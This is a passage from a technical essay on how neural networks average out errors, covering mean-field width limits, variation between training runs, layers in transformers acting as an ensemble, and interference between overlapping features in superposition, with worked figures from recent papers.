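1/L + √D/√(LM) + 1/√D

The first term comes from the finite number of layers. The second comes from the finite sample of neurons, and it contains LM because neurons in different layers help average out one another's sampling error, as *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) had shown. The third comes from the limited width of the stream.

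For a fixed number of weights, reducing one of the three terms can increase another. A network with P weights in the best possible shape has an error of order P<sup>−1/6</sup>, so reducing the error tenfold takes a million times as many weights. In experiments the error of the outputs was somewhat smaller than the proof guarantees, and Chaintron and colleagues conjecture that it shrinks as P<sup>−1/5</sup>. A tenfold reduction would then still take 100,000 times as many weights. Leaving constants aside, the 1/√N rule applied to all 175 billion weights of GPT-3 would give an error of about two parts in a million, whereas P<sup>−1/5</sup> gives 0.6 percent and P<sup>−1/6</sup> gives 1.3 percent.

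The theorem applies formally to some transformers, but its constants grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and examples, so it guarantees nothing useful about a model after a full training run. The experiments covered only 15 steps on 10 random examples. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) reports a width error close to 1/√n throughout training, where n is the width, but only over 15 steps and in networks without nonlinear neurons.

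In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on more realistic tasks by training networks of different widths in the feature-learning scaling and checking when further widening stopped making much difference. On a simple set of five million small images, a width of 128 was enough for a full pass through the data. ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, required about 512. Transformers trained to predict Wikipedia text required about 4,000, less than GPT-3's 12,288. Wide networks agreed in their average loss and in their predictions on individual test inputs, and their internal representations were similar.

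On the harder tasks, however, narrower networks gradually fell behind during training. Vyas and colleagues then averaged the outputs of several networks of the same width to remove the variation due to random starting weights. They found that this variation was inversely proportional to width. A single wide network still beat the averages of narrower ones, and this systematic gap was much larger than the gap due to random variation. The loss also approached its limit at a rate that depended on the task, instead of the 1/N rate that theory predicts for small deviations from the mean-field limit.

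Bordelon and Pehlevan saw something similar in networks that classify small photographs. Averaging eight narrow networks didn't make up for their slower learning. Greater width evidently does more for a network than cancel random errors, so evidence that larger models are better only weakly supports the claim that averaging is the reason.

### The edge of self-averaging

Physicists call a quantity self-averaging if its value in one large system is close to its average over many such systems. They test this by checking whether the variance between systems, divided by the square of the mean, falls to zero as the systems grow. By this definition, the outputs of networks that obey the mean-field theorems are self-averaging, at least wherever their limit isn't zero.

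Self-averaging is weakest near critical points, where a system is about to switch between two kinds of behavior. In a deep network with random weights, one such point separates networks in which small differences between inputs die out from layer to layer and networks in which they grow. In *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024) calculated how much the kernels of such networks vary over random weights. The variance is of order 1/N but is especially large near a critical point. They found that this variation helps networks learn features. In their theory, training gives more influence to kernels that suit the data, so it can adapt more strongly when the kernels of random networks vary more. A network with perfectly self-averaging kernels couldn't learn features in this way.

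Martin (2026), in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, proposes that the strongest learning happens at the boundary of self-averaging. The proposal draws on measurements of how strongly a layer's weights amplify different directions of its input. Squaring the amplification factors gives, up to a constant, the layer's eigenvalues λ. In many well-trained layers, the number of large eigenvalues falls off roughly as λ<sup>−α</sup>, and in the best ones α is often close to 2. Researchers have fitted this power law to thousands of layers from hundreds of models.

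At α = 2, every tenfold range of eigenvalues contributes equally to their sum. When α is below 2, the few largest eigenvalues dominate the sum. Martin hypothesizes that a layer with α below 2 stops being self-averaging and overfits, fitting peculiarities of its training data that don't carry over to new data. The exponents have been measured, but the support for a link to self-averaging comes from analogies with statistics and physics. A direct test would train the same architecture many times at several sizes and check whether the relative variance stops shrinking when α reaches 2.

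### How much do training runs differ?

For language models, the variation between runs is small by some measures. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten training runs at each of five model sizes and finds language modelling largely stable, with some exceptions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the order of the data varied. Varying only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the order gave 0.0072. If the two sources of noise were independent, their variances would add, and varying both would give 0.0105. Each measured figure comes from only five runs and could easily be off by a third, but the pattern fits earlier evidence that any small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation.

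Training runs that perform almost identically on familiar inputs can perform very differently on others. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes six training runs of a speech recognition model that differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. On held-out recordings from the collection used in training, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. Someone who saw only the first result would have concluded that the model was self-averaging.

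Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new purpose, also adds variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeating the same recipe with a different random seed changed the results by roughly twice the sampling error that people usually quote. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports tests for human-like cognitive biases in models fine-tuned with three seeds. Some biases were consistent, while others were almost absent with one seed and strong with another. Biases averaged over the seeds correlated strongly with those of a fully fine-tuned model, so the variation behaved partly like noise around a common pattern. But each user gets a single model, which may strongly show a bias that is weak on average.

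### Random and systematic errors in one model

The random choice of tokens also makes a single model's answers vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this variation to split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The gap between narrow and wide networks is not bias in this sense, because it isn't measured against the right answer. Averaging k independent answers divides the variance by k but doesn't change the bias. If a squared error of 0.20 consists of 0.15 variance and 0.05 squared bias, averaging 30 answers reduces it to 0.055. If it consists of 0.05 variance and 0.15 squared bias, it only falls to about 0.152.

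Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from several 2025 models, on science questions, programming tasks and tests of safety-related behavior. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because hard questions require more reasoning. But when the researchers divided the answers to each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning, variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer answers, though both groups were about equally accurate. This would be expected if small random differences grow along a chain of steps.

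They also compared models of different sizes from one family, up to 32 billion weights. The larger models made fewer errors overall. Variance made up a smaller share of their remaining error on easy questions and tended to make up a larger share on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Where the share rose, bias had fallen faster with size than variance had. If size helped mainly by averaging, we would expect the opposite. Combining several answers did reduce the variance. That works for multiple-choice questions, but a model that has already carried out one sequence of actions can't average it with others.

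### One input and many networks, or one network and many inputs

Mean-field theorems concern one input across many possible networks, but people who use a particular model need to know how that network behaves across many possible inputs. Physicists call an average over inputs with the weights fixed "quenched" and an average that includes the weights "annealed", and the two can differ completely.

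When a network has random weights and one hidden layer of n neurons that replace negative totals with zero, its output for any input averages exactly zero over all possible weights. This is because each final weight is as likely to be positive as negative. But the mean output of one particular network over random inputs is usually well away from zero. If the inputs are standard Gaussian numbers and the weights have variance 2/n, this mean has a typical size of 0.8, compared with 1.4 for a single output, and making the network wider doesn't reduce it. The average over weights is therefore a wrong prediction of the mean output for nearly every individual network.

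In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a particular network's mean output over random inputs without running any inputs through it. They work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of successive layers. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and work out the distribution of the activations layer by layer. The more obvious method, sampling, is to run many random inputs through the network and average the outputs.

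Their method describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are means, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants according to an exact rule. The neurons' nonlinear function is harder to handle, so the method replaces it with a series of polynomials and keeps only a limited number of terms. This is accurate in very wide networks because two different neurons in a layer usually have a covariance of only about 1/√n, and the omitted terms, which contain higher powers of that covariance, are tiny. A neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink, so the method has to treat it separately. Without this correction and one other, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

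If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error falls as 1/n<sup>K</sup>, which Wu and colleagues confirmed on networks up to 256 neurons wide. They conjecture that for L hidden layers the error, relative to the variance of a single output, is at most

c<sub>K</sub> × (L/n)<sup>K</sup>

where c<sub>K</sub> depends only on K. For 4 layers, a width of 256 and K = 3, the second factor is (1/64)<sup>3</sup>, or about four in a million. If c<sub>K</sub> were 1, the method would be as accurate as averaging about 260,000 random inputs. Doubling the depth would make the error eight times as large. In the experiments, the best versions beat sampling with the same amount of computation by a factor of about 1,000 for 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 for 4. With 8 layers they started to do worse than sampling at K = 4. The method also does well at estimating the probability of rare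 outputs.

These results are for random weights. GPT-3's 96 layers and width of 12,288 would make L/n a favorable 1/128, but training has given its weights a structure that the error analysis doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues tried training a small network with their estimates in place of sampled inputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights were no longer random after the first steps. For trained networks, they suggest separating the weights into a structured part, which training selected because it lowers the loss, and a remainder that is random enough for averaging arguments to apply. Finding the structured part would probably require a record of how training produced it, and they leave that to future work.

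## Layers that average one another's errors

The theorems about wide networks mostly concern neurons that work in parallel. Layers work in sequence, and a sequence of steps usually gets less reliable as it gets longer. Yet language models have generally improved as developers added layers. One possible reason is that most layers in a transformer produce something like repeated rough estimates of the same correction. The network adds these estimates together, so their errors could partly cancel. These errors mostly vary over inputs, not between training runs.

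### How the residual stream turns a chain into a sum

In a plain network, each layer replaces the activations it receives, whereas a transformer's layers only add to the residual stream. If h<sub>0</sub> is the starting vector, h<sub>1</sub> the stream after one layer, and F<sub>1</sub>, F<sub>2</sub> and so on are the layers' computations, the final stream of a network with L layers is

h<sub>L</sub> = h<sub>0</sub> + F<sub>1</sub>(h<sub>0</sub>) + F<sub>2</sub>(h<sub>1</sub>) + … + F<sub>L</sub>(h<sub>L−1</sub>)

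Deleting a layer from this sum removes one term and affects the later terms only through a small change in the stream. In a plain network, the next layer would instead receive a kind of input it never had in training.

Layers can depend on one another even when deleting or swapping them has little effect. Suppose each of 24 layers increases the number it receives by one twenty-fourth. A starting value of 1 grows to 2.66, but it would reach only 2 if every layer calculated its increase from the original 1. The difference arises because each layer builds on the increases from earlier layers. Yet deleting any one layer lowers the result by just 4 percent, and swapping two doesn't change it.

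### Three accounts of depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three accounts of how language models use their layers. In the abstraction account, each layer builds on the one before, so early layers might handle syntax, middle layers meaning and late layers complex reasoning. In the smooth-path account, the layers move the residual stream along a smooth curve in small steps, and a deeper network takes smaller steps. In the averaging account, many layers approximate the same overall change with different errors, which partly cancel when the layers' outputs are added.

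If layers built up abstractions, simple tokens should need fewer layers, so the residual stream would stop changing earlier for some tokens than for others. A deeper model would have much the same early layers as a shallower one, with new kinds of processing in its later layers. If the smooth-path or averaging account is right, the stream should keep changing for almost all tokens, and each layer should change it less in a deeper model.

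Liu and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410m, an open language model with 24 layers, and measured the angle by which each layer turned each token's stream. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6 percent of tokens, each middle layer turned the stream by roughly 26 degrees. The streams of the other 0.4 percent barely changed in the middle layers, and the ones the researchers checked belonged to the first tokens of their documents. In Pythia models of different depths, the average turn in a middle layer was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Two other model families gave similar results.

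This is evidence against a simple version of the abstraction account. But an angle only measures how much a layer changes the stream, and a model could build abstractions in equal steps for every token.

Liu and colleagues then compared the updates of neighboring layers. The updates should point in nearly the same direction if the path is smooth, but in Pythia they were only weakly correlated. This result favors averaging, although the researchers note that they had no reference for how large the correlation should be.

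They also examined how loss depends on depth, using 203 data points from Chinchilla, a 2022 project in which DeepMind trained language models of many sizes. They fitted separate terms for width, depth and the number of training tokens:

loss = c<sub>1</sub>/width<sup>0.98</sup> + c<sub>2</sub>/depth<sup>1.2</sup> + c<sub>3</sub>/tokens<sup>0.30</sup> + constant

The formula missed the measured losses by 0.4 percent on average. The depth exponent has a standard error of 0.3, so it is compatible with 1, the value expected from averaging. Leaving the first and last layers out of the count gave an exponent of 1.1 ± 0.2. Refitting the formula to random resamples of the data gave an average exponent of 1.01 with a spread of 0.02, which is hard to reconcile with a standard error of 0.3. The larger uncertainty seems more believable, because the deeper Chinchilla models were usually wider too, which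 makes the effects of depth and width hard to separate.

### Why independent errors make loss fall as 1/depth

Suppose each of L layers approximates the whole change that the network needs to make, with an error of typical size σ, and adds 1/L of its approximation to the stream. The final error is then the average of the L errors. If they are independent, its typical size is σ/√L. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, because the slope at the minimum is zero and the squared term is the largest one left. The extra loss is therefore proportional to σ²/L, and going from 24 layers to 48 halves it.

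If all the layers make the same error, averaging leaves it unchanged, and the extra loss stays proportional to σ² however many layers there are.

For a smooth path, the loss falls as 1/L³ once training has finished. Replacing a short piece of the curve with a straight step of length 1/L causes an error of order 1/L². Over L steps, independent errors of this size add up to √L × 1/L² = 1/L<sup>3/2</sup>, and the loss scales as the square of this total. Before training has finished, each step also has a training error of order 1/L. These errors add up to 1/√L, so the loss falls as 1/L, as it does with averaging.

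Liu and colleagues tested this on small residual networks without attention, which learned to imitate a fixed "teacher" network with 128 layers. These "students" had between 6 and 48 layers of the same width as the teacher's, so only their depth limited them. In one version, all the teacher's layers had the same weights, which gave the students a smooth path to follow. In the other, the layers had independent random weights, so the teacher's residual stream moved more like a random walk.

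With independent teacher weights, the students' loss fell roughly as 1/depth. Like Pythia's layers, theirs made updates of even size that were inversely proportional to the network's depth, and neighboring updates were nearly at right angles. With identical teacher layers, the loss fell roughly as 1/depth³ when the teacher spread its probability over many outputs. It fell roughly as 1/depth when the teacher put most of its probability on a few outputs, which made the students learn more slowly, and the exponent was still rising as training went on.

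The exponent is therefore weaker evidence for averaging than it first appears. Text often has one very likely next token, so a language model whose training is unfinished might also be following a smooth path. Liu and colleagues think this unlikely because they are interested in loss after training has converged, where a smooth path would give an exponent of 3. The weak correlation between neighboring updates seems a better reason to prefer averaging. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other mechanisms that would give the same exponent and similar updates.

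### The error that all layers share

Layers that learned from the same data are unlikely to have fully independent errors. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the error that layers share from the rest in a simplified transformer. Its layers all use the same unchanging context, and its answer is exactly the average of L predictions, one from each layer.

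Write A for the average squared error of a single layer's prediction, and C for the average product of two different layers' errors. The same arithmetic as for correlated components then gives the network's average squared error:

R = C + (A − C)/L

C is the error that all the layers share, and A − C measures how much they disagree. If A is 1 and C is 0.2, the loss is 1 with one layer, 0.30 with eight and 0.21 with 64, and adding more layers can't bring it below 0.2.

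With A = σ² and C = ρσ², this becomes the formula for the variance of an average of correlated values. But Peng and colleagues measure errors from the right answer, so C also includes any constant offset, which a variance excludes. The two degrees by which all the thermometers were wrong are an offset of this kind.

The equation holds for any set of predictions, so it doesn't prove that loss falls as 1/L. Peng and colleagues point out that the evidence for this has to come from measurements. A deeper network has its own values of A and C, and the loss follows 1/L only if these values converge as L grows.

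This was tested with a retrieval task. The network receives a list of examples, each a vector with a numerical label, followed by a new vector. It has to find the two examples whose vectors are most similar to the new one and average their labels. Language models do something similar when they find earlier text that matches the current text and copy what followed it.

Attention gives each example a weight and adds up the weighted labels. The ideal weights here are one half for each of the two best matches and zero for everything else. Standard attention computes its weights with a smooth function called softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of a similarity score. Suppose a list has three examples with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Softmax can't give them weights of 50, 50 and 0 percent, whatever number the similarities are multiplied by first. Using the similarities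 directly as scores gives 37, 33 and 30 percent. Multiplying them by 10 gives 67, 24 and 9 percent, and multiplying them by 50 puts 99 percent on the best match.

Each layer learns its own way of scoring similarity, so the layers make somewhat different mistakes on the same list, and the differences average out. All the layers share the mismatch between smooth weights and a sharp cutoff, so averaging doesn't remove it. In the experiments, A − C and C both approached constants as networks got deeper, and the loss approached its floor roughly as 1/L. C rose slightly toward its final value, so additional layers helped a little less than the (A − C)/L term alone would suggest.

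Peng and colleagues also trained a version without softmax, whose weights are proportional to the scores. None of its layers can single out individual examples, so adding layers can't correct this failure. Its loss stopped falling after one or two layers, at about 23, in a setting where the lowest loss with softmax was about 1.3. By contrast, when the task was to copy the label of the best match, one softmax layer solved it perfectly and left no error for further layers to average.

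Averaging helped most on difficult inputs. On the easiest of 10,240 new lists, a one-layer network's attention weights were slightly closer to the ideal than a 256-layer network's, but on the hardest lists they were much further from it. Different layers failed on different lists, so other layers could compensate. Averaging therefore made the network more reliable across inputs, though the new lists came from the same distribution as the training lists.

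It is less clear how much of this carries over to full transformers, whose layers also change the context that later layers use. When Peng and colleagues allowed such changes, loss still fell with depth for the two best matches, but extra layers didn't help when the task was to average the 16 best. Peng and colleagues leave a rigorous decomposition for language models to future work.

### Deleting, swapping and copying layers

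If a layer provides one of many similar estimates, a trained model should keep working without it. In 2016, Veit and colleagues found that image networks with a residual stream still work after a layer is deleted, while comparable networks without a residual stream do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats the experiment on a transformer and finds that only the first layer is crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighboring ones in several language models. The altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of the original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust.

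More recently, *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) measured how deletions affect perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Some of the results are in the table.

| Model | Deleted layers | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) | 5 | 5.1% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5, 13 and 15 | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 11 | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10, 11, 12, 25 and 28 | 57.2% |
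| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 17 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15, 17, 18, 19 and 20 | 45.4% |

In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that the damage from deleting each of the three layers alone added up to 17 percent, but deleting all three together did 22.3 percent damage. Garcia attributes the difference to each deletion disturbing the input to later layers. But the combined damage could exceed the sum even if the layers formed a pure average. Deleting k layers removes k shares from the sum. If the shares are equal and point in the same direction, the error is k times as large as for one layer, and the extra loss is k² times as large.

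The difference between layers 6 and 17 of Qwen3-8B is harder to explain by averaging. Deleting one does about 30 times as much damage as deleting the other, so they can't be equal members of one ensemble.

Copying one layer over another is a better test of whether they estimate the same thing than swapping them. If they do, copying should do little harm. Swapping can be harmless even when layers have nothing in common, because the terms of a sum can come in any order. Garcia measured the harm by how far the next-token probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 pairs of neighboring layers scored below 0.05. In Qwen3-8B, no pair scored below 0.10, although swapping layers did less harm than copying them. Qwen3-8B's layers therefore look more like different contributions to a sum than repeated estimates of one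 quantity.

### Groups of layers with different jobs

A possible compromise is that layers average one another's errors within groups, and each group does a different job. Liu and colleagues consider this compatible with their results, since a deeper model could have larger groups. They illustrate it with Pythia-12b and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". They corrupted the representation of "The Space Needle" so that the model failed, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see where this recovered the answer. Two groups of layers stood out, an earlier one that seems to retrieve information about the Space Needle and a later one that seems to extract the city.

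Other experiments find boundaries between groups of layers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a 36-layer model in which skipping or repeating a block of layers ruins accuracy if the block crosses layer 6, while skipping layers after layer 25 does little harm. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that layers in the second half of a model affect later computations less than those in the first half, and seem mostly to refine the prediction independently of one another. Lad and colleagues propose four stages of processing and call the third "prediction ensembling". If layers do average one another's errors, they probably do so in the later part of the model.

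Whether deleted layers are adjacent can also matter. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) tests this on LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. When the researchers skipped eight layers but avoided consecutive ones, the model kept 94 percent of its score on school mathematics problems and 60 percent on programming tasks. When they allowed consecutive layers to be skipped, it kept only 40 percent and 8 percent. Skipping neighbors may remove most of a group at once, which would explain the difference. But Garcia found that in Qwen3-8B, deleting three layers close together raised perplexity by 10.2 percent, while deleting three further apart raised it by 15.3 percent. The boundaries of the groups probably matter more than the distance between deleted layers.

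Averaging reduces error less when it happens only within groups of layers. If 96 layers formed four equal groups, averaging within a group would reduce independent errors by a factor of √24, or about 5, instead of √96, or about 10. Each group's remaining error would also affect the next group.

Another way to test whether layers merely average is to put them side by side. *Sliding Networks* (Zhou and Bordelon, 2026) merged narrow layers into fewer, wider ones while keeping the total number of neurons fixed. If the layers only averaged independent estimates from the same input, a single wide layer should do about as well as many narrow ones. In a small transformer trained on Shakespeare, a single attention-and-neuron block had the lowest training loss, though this was from one run per shape. With GPT-2, however, 12 or 24 blocks did substantially better than one block with the same number of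 weights and training tokens. So at least in GPT-2, layers do more than average independent estimates.

### Layers can depend on each other and still average

Zhou and Bordelon also work out what averaging over layers requires in a trained network. The noise in their theory comes mainly from random starting weights, so it varies between training runs. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, which has a limited width, the layers share part of this noise, and adding more layers can't average that part away.

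By one estimate, the outputs of a network trained with a common method such as Adam differ from their limit by about 1/√D + 1/L + 1/√(ML), up to constants, where D is the width of the stream, L is the number of layers and M is the number of neurons per layer. GPT-3 has 12,288 numbers in its stream and 96 layers of 49,152 neurons each, so the three terms are about 0.009, 0.010 and 0.0005. By this rough measure, the stream's limited width contributes about 20 times as much error as the limited number of neurons.

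The last term requires a condition on how the layers' fluctuations combine. We can write the part of the output's deviation that isn't shared as an average of L fluctuations, one per layer. Each fluctuation must include all the effects that the layer's randomness has on the output through other layers. The absolute covariances of all pairs of fluctuations, including each with itself, must sum to at most a constant times L/M. Dividing this sum by L² then bounds the variance of the average by a constant times 1/(ML).

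L layers form L² pairs, so either most pairs must have very small covariances or only nearby layers can have large ones. Training makes the layers depend on one another, but this condition doesn't require them to be independent. Two layers with closely related weights can still affect the output through fluctuations that mostly cancel, while two apparently unrelated layers can pass on the same error from the residual stream. Zhou and Bordelon offer this limit on covariances as a sufficient condition, and checking it in a language model would require tracing each layer's effect to the output.

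Correlation between layers' updates does not show how correlated their errors are, because layers that estimate the same correction share a signal, which should also make their updates correlated. Only correlation between the errors limits averaging, and separating it from the shared signal requires knowing what the right update would have been. In trained GPT-2 models, Zhou and Bordelon found that the squared length of the sum of the updates was substantially larger than the sum of their squared lengths. The two would be equal if the updates were all at right angles, so the updates are positively correlated overall. This is compatible with the weak correlation between neighboring layers' updates in Pythia, because small correlations add up over many pairs. For 24 updates of equal length, a correlation of 0.05 between every pair more than doubles the squared length of the sum.

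### Rare tokens in an average loss

The evidence for inverse-depth scaling in language models comes from loss averaged over very many tokens, so a rare input that made many layers err together might not show up in it. If a model's loss rose by 10 on one token in a million, the average would rise by 0.00001, too little to detect in a fit that is off by 0.4 percent. In Pythia, the first tokens of documents barely change in the middle layers, but they are so few that Liu and colleagues could leave them out of their explanation of the average.

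The effect of overwriting one layer with another varies a good deal even among ordinary prompts. When Garcia did this with layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium, the model's two most similar layers, the next-token probabilities changed by 0.036 on average over 100 prompts, but by 0.25 on the worst prompt.

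## Overlapping features as a source of random noise

The layers of a transformer share one residual stream, and a stream of m numbers can hold only m directions at right angles to one another. Language models seem to represent many more features than that. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's study extracting features from Claude 3 Sonnet, calls this superposition. Some features' directions must therefore overlap, so a neuron that measures one feature also picks up a little of the others. This false signal, called interference, varies across inputs because it depends on which other features are present. If it comes from many unrelated features, their contributions largely cancel, and the neuron is accurate on most inputs.

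### Signal and interference

Let d be the number of features and m the number of dimensions, with d larger than m. In the standard model, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use throughout their survey of the field, each feature i has a direction w<sub>i</sub>, here of length 1, and a value f<sub>i</sub>, which is 0 when the feature is absent. The activations are the sum

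h = f<sub>1</sub>w<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>w<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>d</sub>w<sub>d</sub>

To measure feature i, a later neuron can multiply each number in h by the matching number in w<sub>i</sub> and add up the products. The result is

readout of feature i = f<sub>i</sub> + the sum of f<sub>j</sub> × (w<sub>i</sub>·w<sub>j</sub>) over all other features j

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. The overlap w<sub>i</sub>·w<sub>j</sub> is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. If the directions for French and chemistry overlap by 0.1, an English text about chemistry adds 0.1 to the readout for French. Features absent from the text add nothing, however many the network can represent.

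A neuron can measure a feature along a direction other than the feature's own. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give an example with two overlapping features in two dimensions, where measuring each feature at right angles to the other removes all interference. But when there are more features than dimensions, no choice of measuring directions can remove all interference for every feature.

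### How much overlap is unavoidable

However we arrange d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps of all pairs (counting each pair in both orders) add up to at least

d(d − m)/m

Five features in two dimensions can have directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each direction then has two neighbors 72 degrees away, with an overlap of 0.31, and two more distant ones 144 degrees away, with an overlap of −0.81. The four squared overlaps for each feature add up to 1.5, so the total for all five features is 7.5. This equals the lower bound of 5 × 3/2, so no other arrangement has a smaller total.

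The proof uses an m-by-m table with one entry for each ordered pair of dimensions, including each dimension paired with itself. Each entry is found by multiplying each direction's coordinates in those two dimensions and adding up the products over all d directions. The squares of the table's entries add up to the same total as the squared overlaps between all ordered pairs of features, including each feature's overlap with itself. The m diagonal entries add up to d because every direction has length 1, so their squares add up to at least d²/m. The total is therefore also at least d²/m. Subtracting the d self-overlaps, which all equal 1, leaves at least d²/m − d, or d(d − m)/m.

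Since there are d(d − 1) ordered pairs, the mean squared overlap is at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), which is close to 1/m when features greatly outnumber dimensions. Random directions have a mean squared overlap of exactly 1/m. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, this random average is only about 4 percent above the minimum, so training can hardly reduce it, though training can still affect which features overlap.

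### Why interference is usually small

The overlap of two random directions in m dimensions is a sum of m products. Each entry in a direction of length 1 has a typical size of 1/√m, so each product has a typical size of 1/m and a random sign. Their sum has a typical size of √m × 1/m = 1/√m, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for 4,096 dimensions.

Suppose k other features are active, each with a value of 1. The interference is then a sum of k overlaps with random signs, and its typical size is

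√k × 1/√m = √(k/m)

With m = 4,096 and k = 100, this is about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. The noise grows with the number of active features and shrinks with the number of dimensions. The averaging is over the dimensions of the stream.

The calculation assumes that activity is sparse, meaning k is much smaller than m. If 4,096 features were active at once, the noise would be as large as the signal. The calculation also assumes that the overlaps have random signs. If all 100 had the same sign, the interference would be about 1.56, which is larger than the signal. The simplest version also assumes that features are active independently of one another.

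*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) relaxes the last assumption. Its theorem requires random directions and feature values that are independent of those directions, but the values can depend on one another in any way. The theorem still holds if two features often occur together, as long as this is unrelated to how their directions overlap. That independence is doubtful in a trained network, because the network learns its directions from the same data that determine which features occur together.

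### Reading one feature or all of them

Suppose a neuron treats a feature as present when its readout is above 0.5. With noise of 0.16, the threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above zero. If the noise is Gaussian, an absent feature crosses it about 0.07 percent of the time. Even this low error rate produces many false alarms when the network represents many features. If it represents 100,000 features and 100 are present, about 70 of the 99,900 absent features will be treated as present, nearly as many as the features that are actually there.

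GPT-3's residual stream, with 12,288 numbers, is three times as wide. This reduces the noise only from 0.16 to 0.09, but it puts the threshold 5.5 typical errors above zero, so the expected number of false alarms falls from about 70 to about 0.0015. Averaging can therefore help a network that makes yes-or-no decisions far more than the 1/√m rule suggests, provided large errors are as rare as the Gaussian curve implies.

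Vompa proves a bound that doesn't rely on the Gaussian approximation. For a given set of k active features with values of at most 1, and with no other noise, every readout is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2d/δ)

If 100 out of 100,000 features are active, a width of about 13,400 is enough to keep the error within 0.5 with 99 percent probability. The required width grows in proportion to the number of active features but only with the logarithm of the total number. A network can therefore represent a very large number of features if few are active at once.

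In simulations with 512 to 4,096 random directions in 64 to 512 dimensions, Vompa found that a Gaussian estimate came close to the actual failure rate when failures were rare. He designed the simulations to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and he calls the connection to language models speculative.

Like the mean-field theorems, this one concerns a single input across many possible networks, because the failure probability is taken over random choices of the directions. If at most 1 percent of possible networks fail on any given input, networks fail on at most 1 percent of inputs on average, and no more than a tenth of them fail on over 10 percent. The theorem doesn't identify which inputs a particular network fails on, and those may be the ones people care about most.

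### Accuracy on every possible input

Garg and colleagues study a stricter requirement, that each feature have one fixed linear readout accurate to within ε for every set of up to k active features with values between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order k² log d is enough, and that a width of order (k²/log k) × log(d/k) is necessary when d is large enough compared with k.

The square appears because the guarantee has to hold even if all k overlaps have the same sign. Keeping every overlap below ε/k is enough to ensure this. Overlaps between random directions are about 1/√m, so the width has to be of order k²/ε², with an extra factor of log d because the limit applies to every pair.

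To show that no other arrangement does much better, Garg and colleagues consider a network that is too narrow. Any large enough group of its features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A counting argument then shows that at least 2k features each interfere with the same readout by more than this amount. At least k of them must push the readout the same way, so an input with just those k features active violates the guarantee. This holds for any readout directions, even if each readout adds a constant and applies an activation function that never decreases, as an ordinary neuron does.

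The table compares the widths that the two proofs show are enough for 100,000 features with errors below 0.5. Both proofs choose directions at random and allow a 1 percent chance that the choice fails.

| Active features | Enough for one given set | Enough for every set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,300 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 13,400 | 2.2 million |

A width of 100,000 is enough to give every feature its own dimension, so with 100 active features, this way of guaranteeing accuracy is worse than doing without superposition.

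The worst inputs can cause far more interference than typical ones. At a width of 4,096, the 100 of 100,000 random directions that overlap most positively with a given feature would together add about 5.3 to its readout, over 30 times the typical interference of 0.16. There are about 10<sup>342</sup> ways to choose 100 features, so no one would choose this set by chance. But features don't occur together at random in text, and an attacker could search for a harmful combination.

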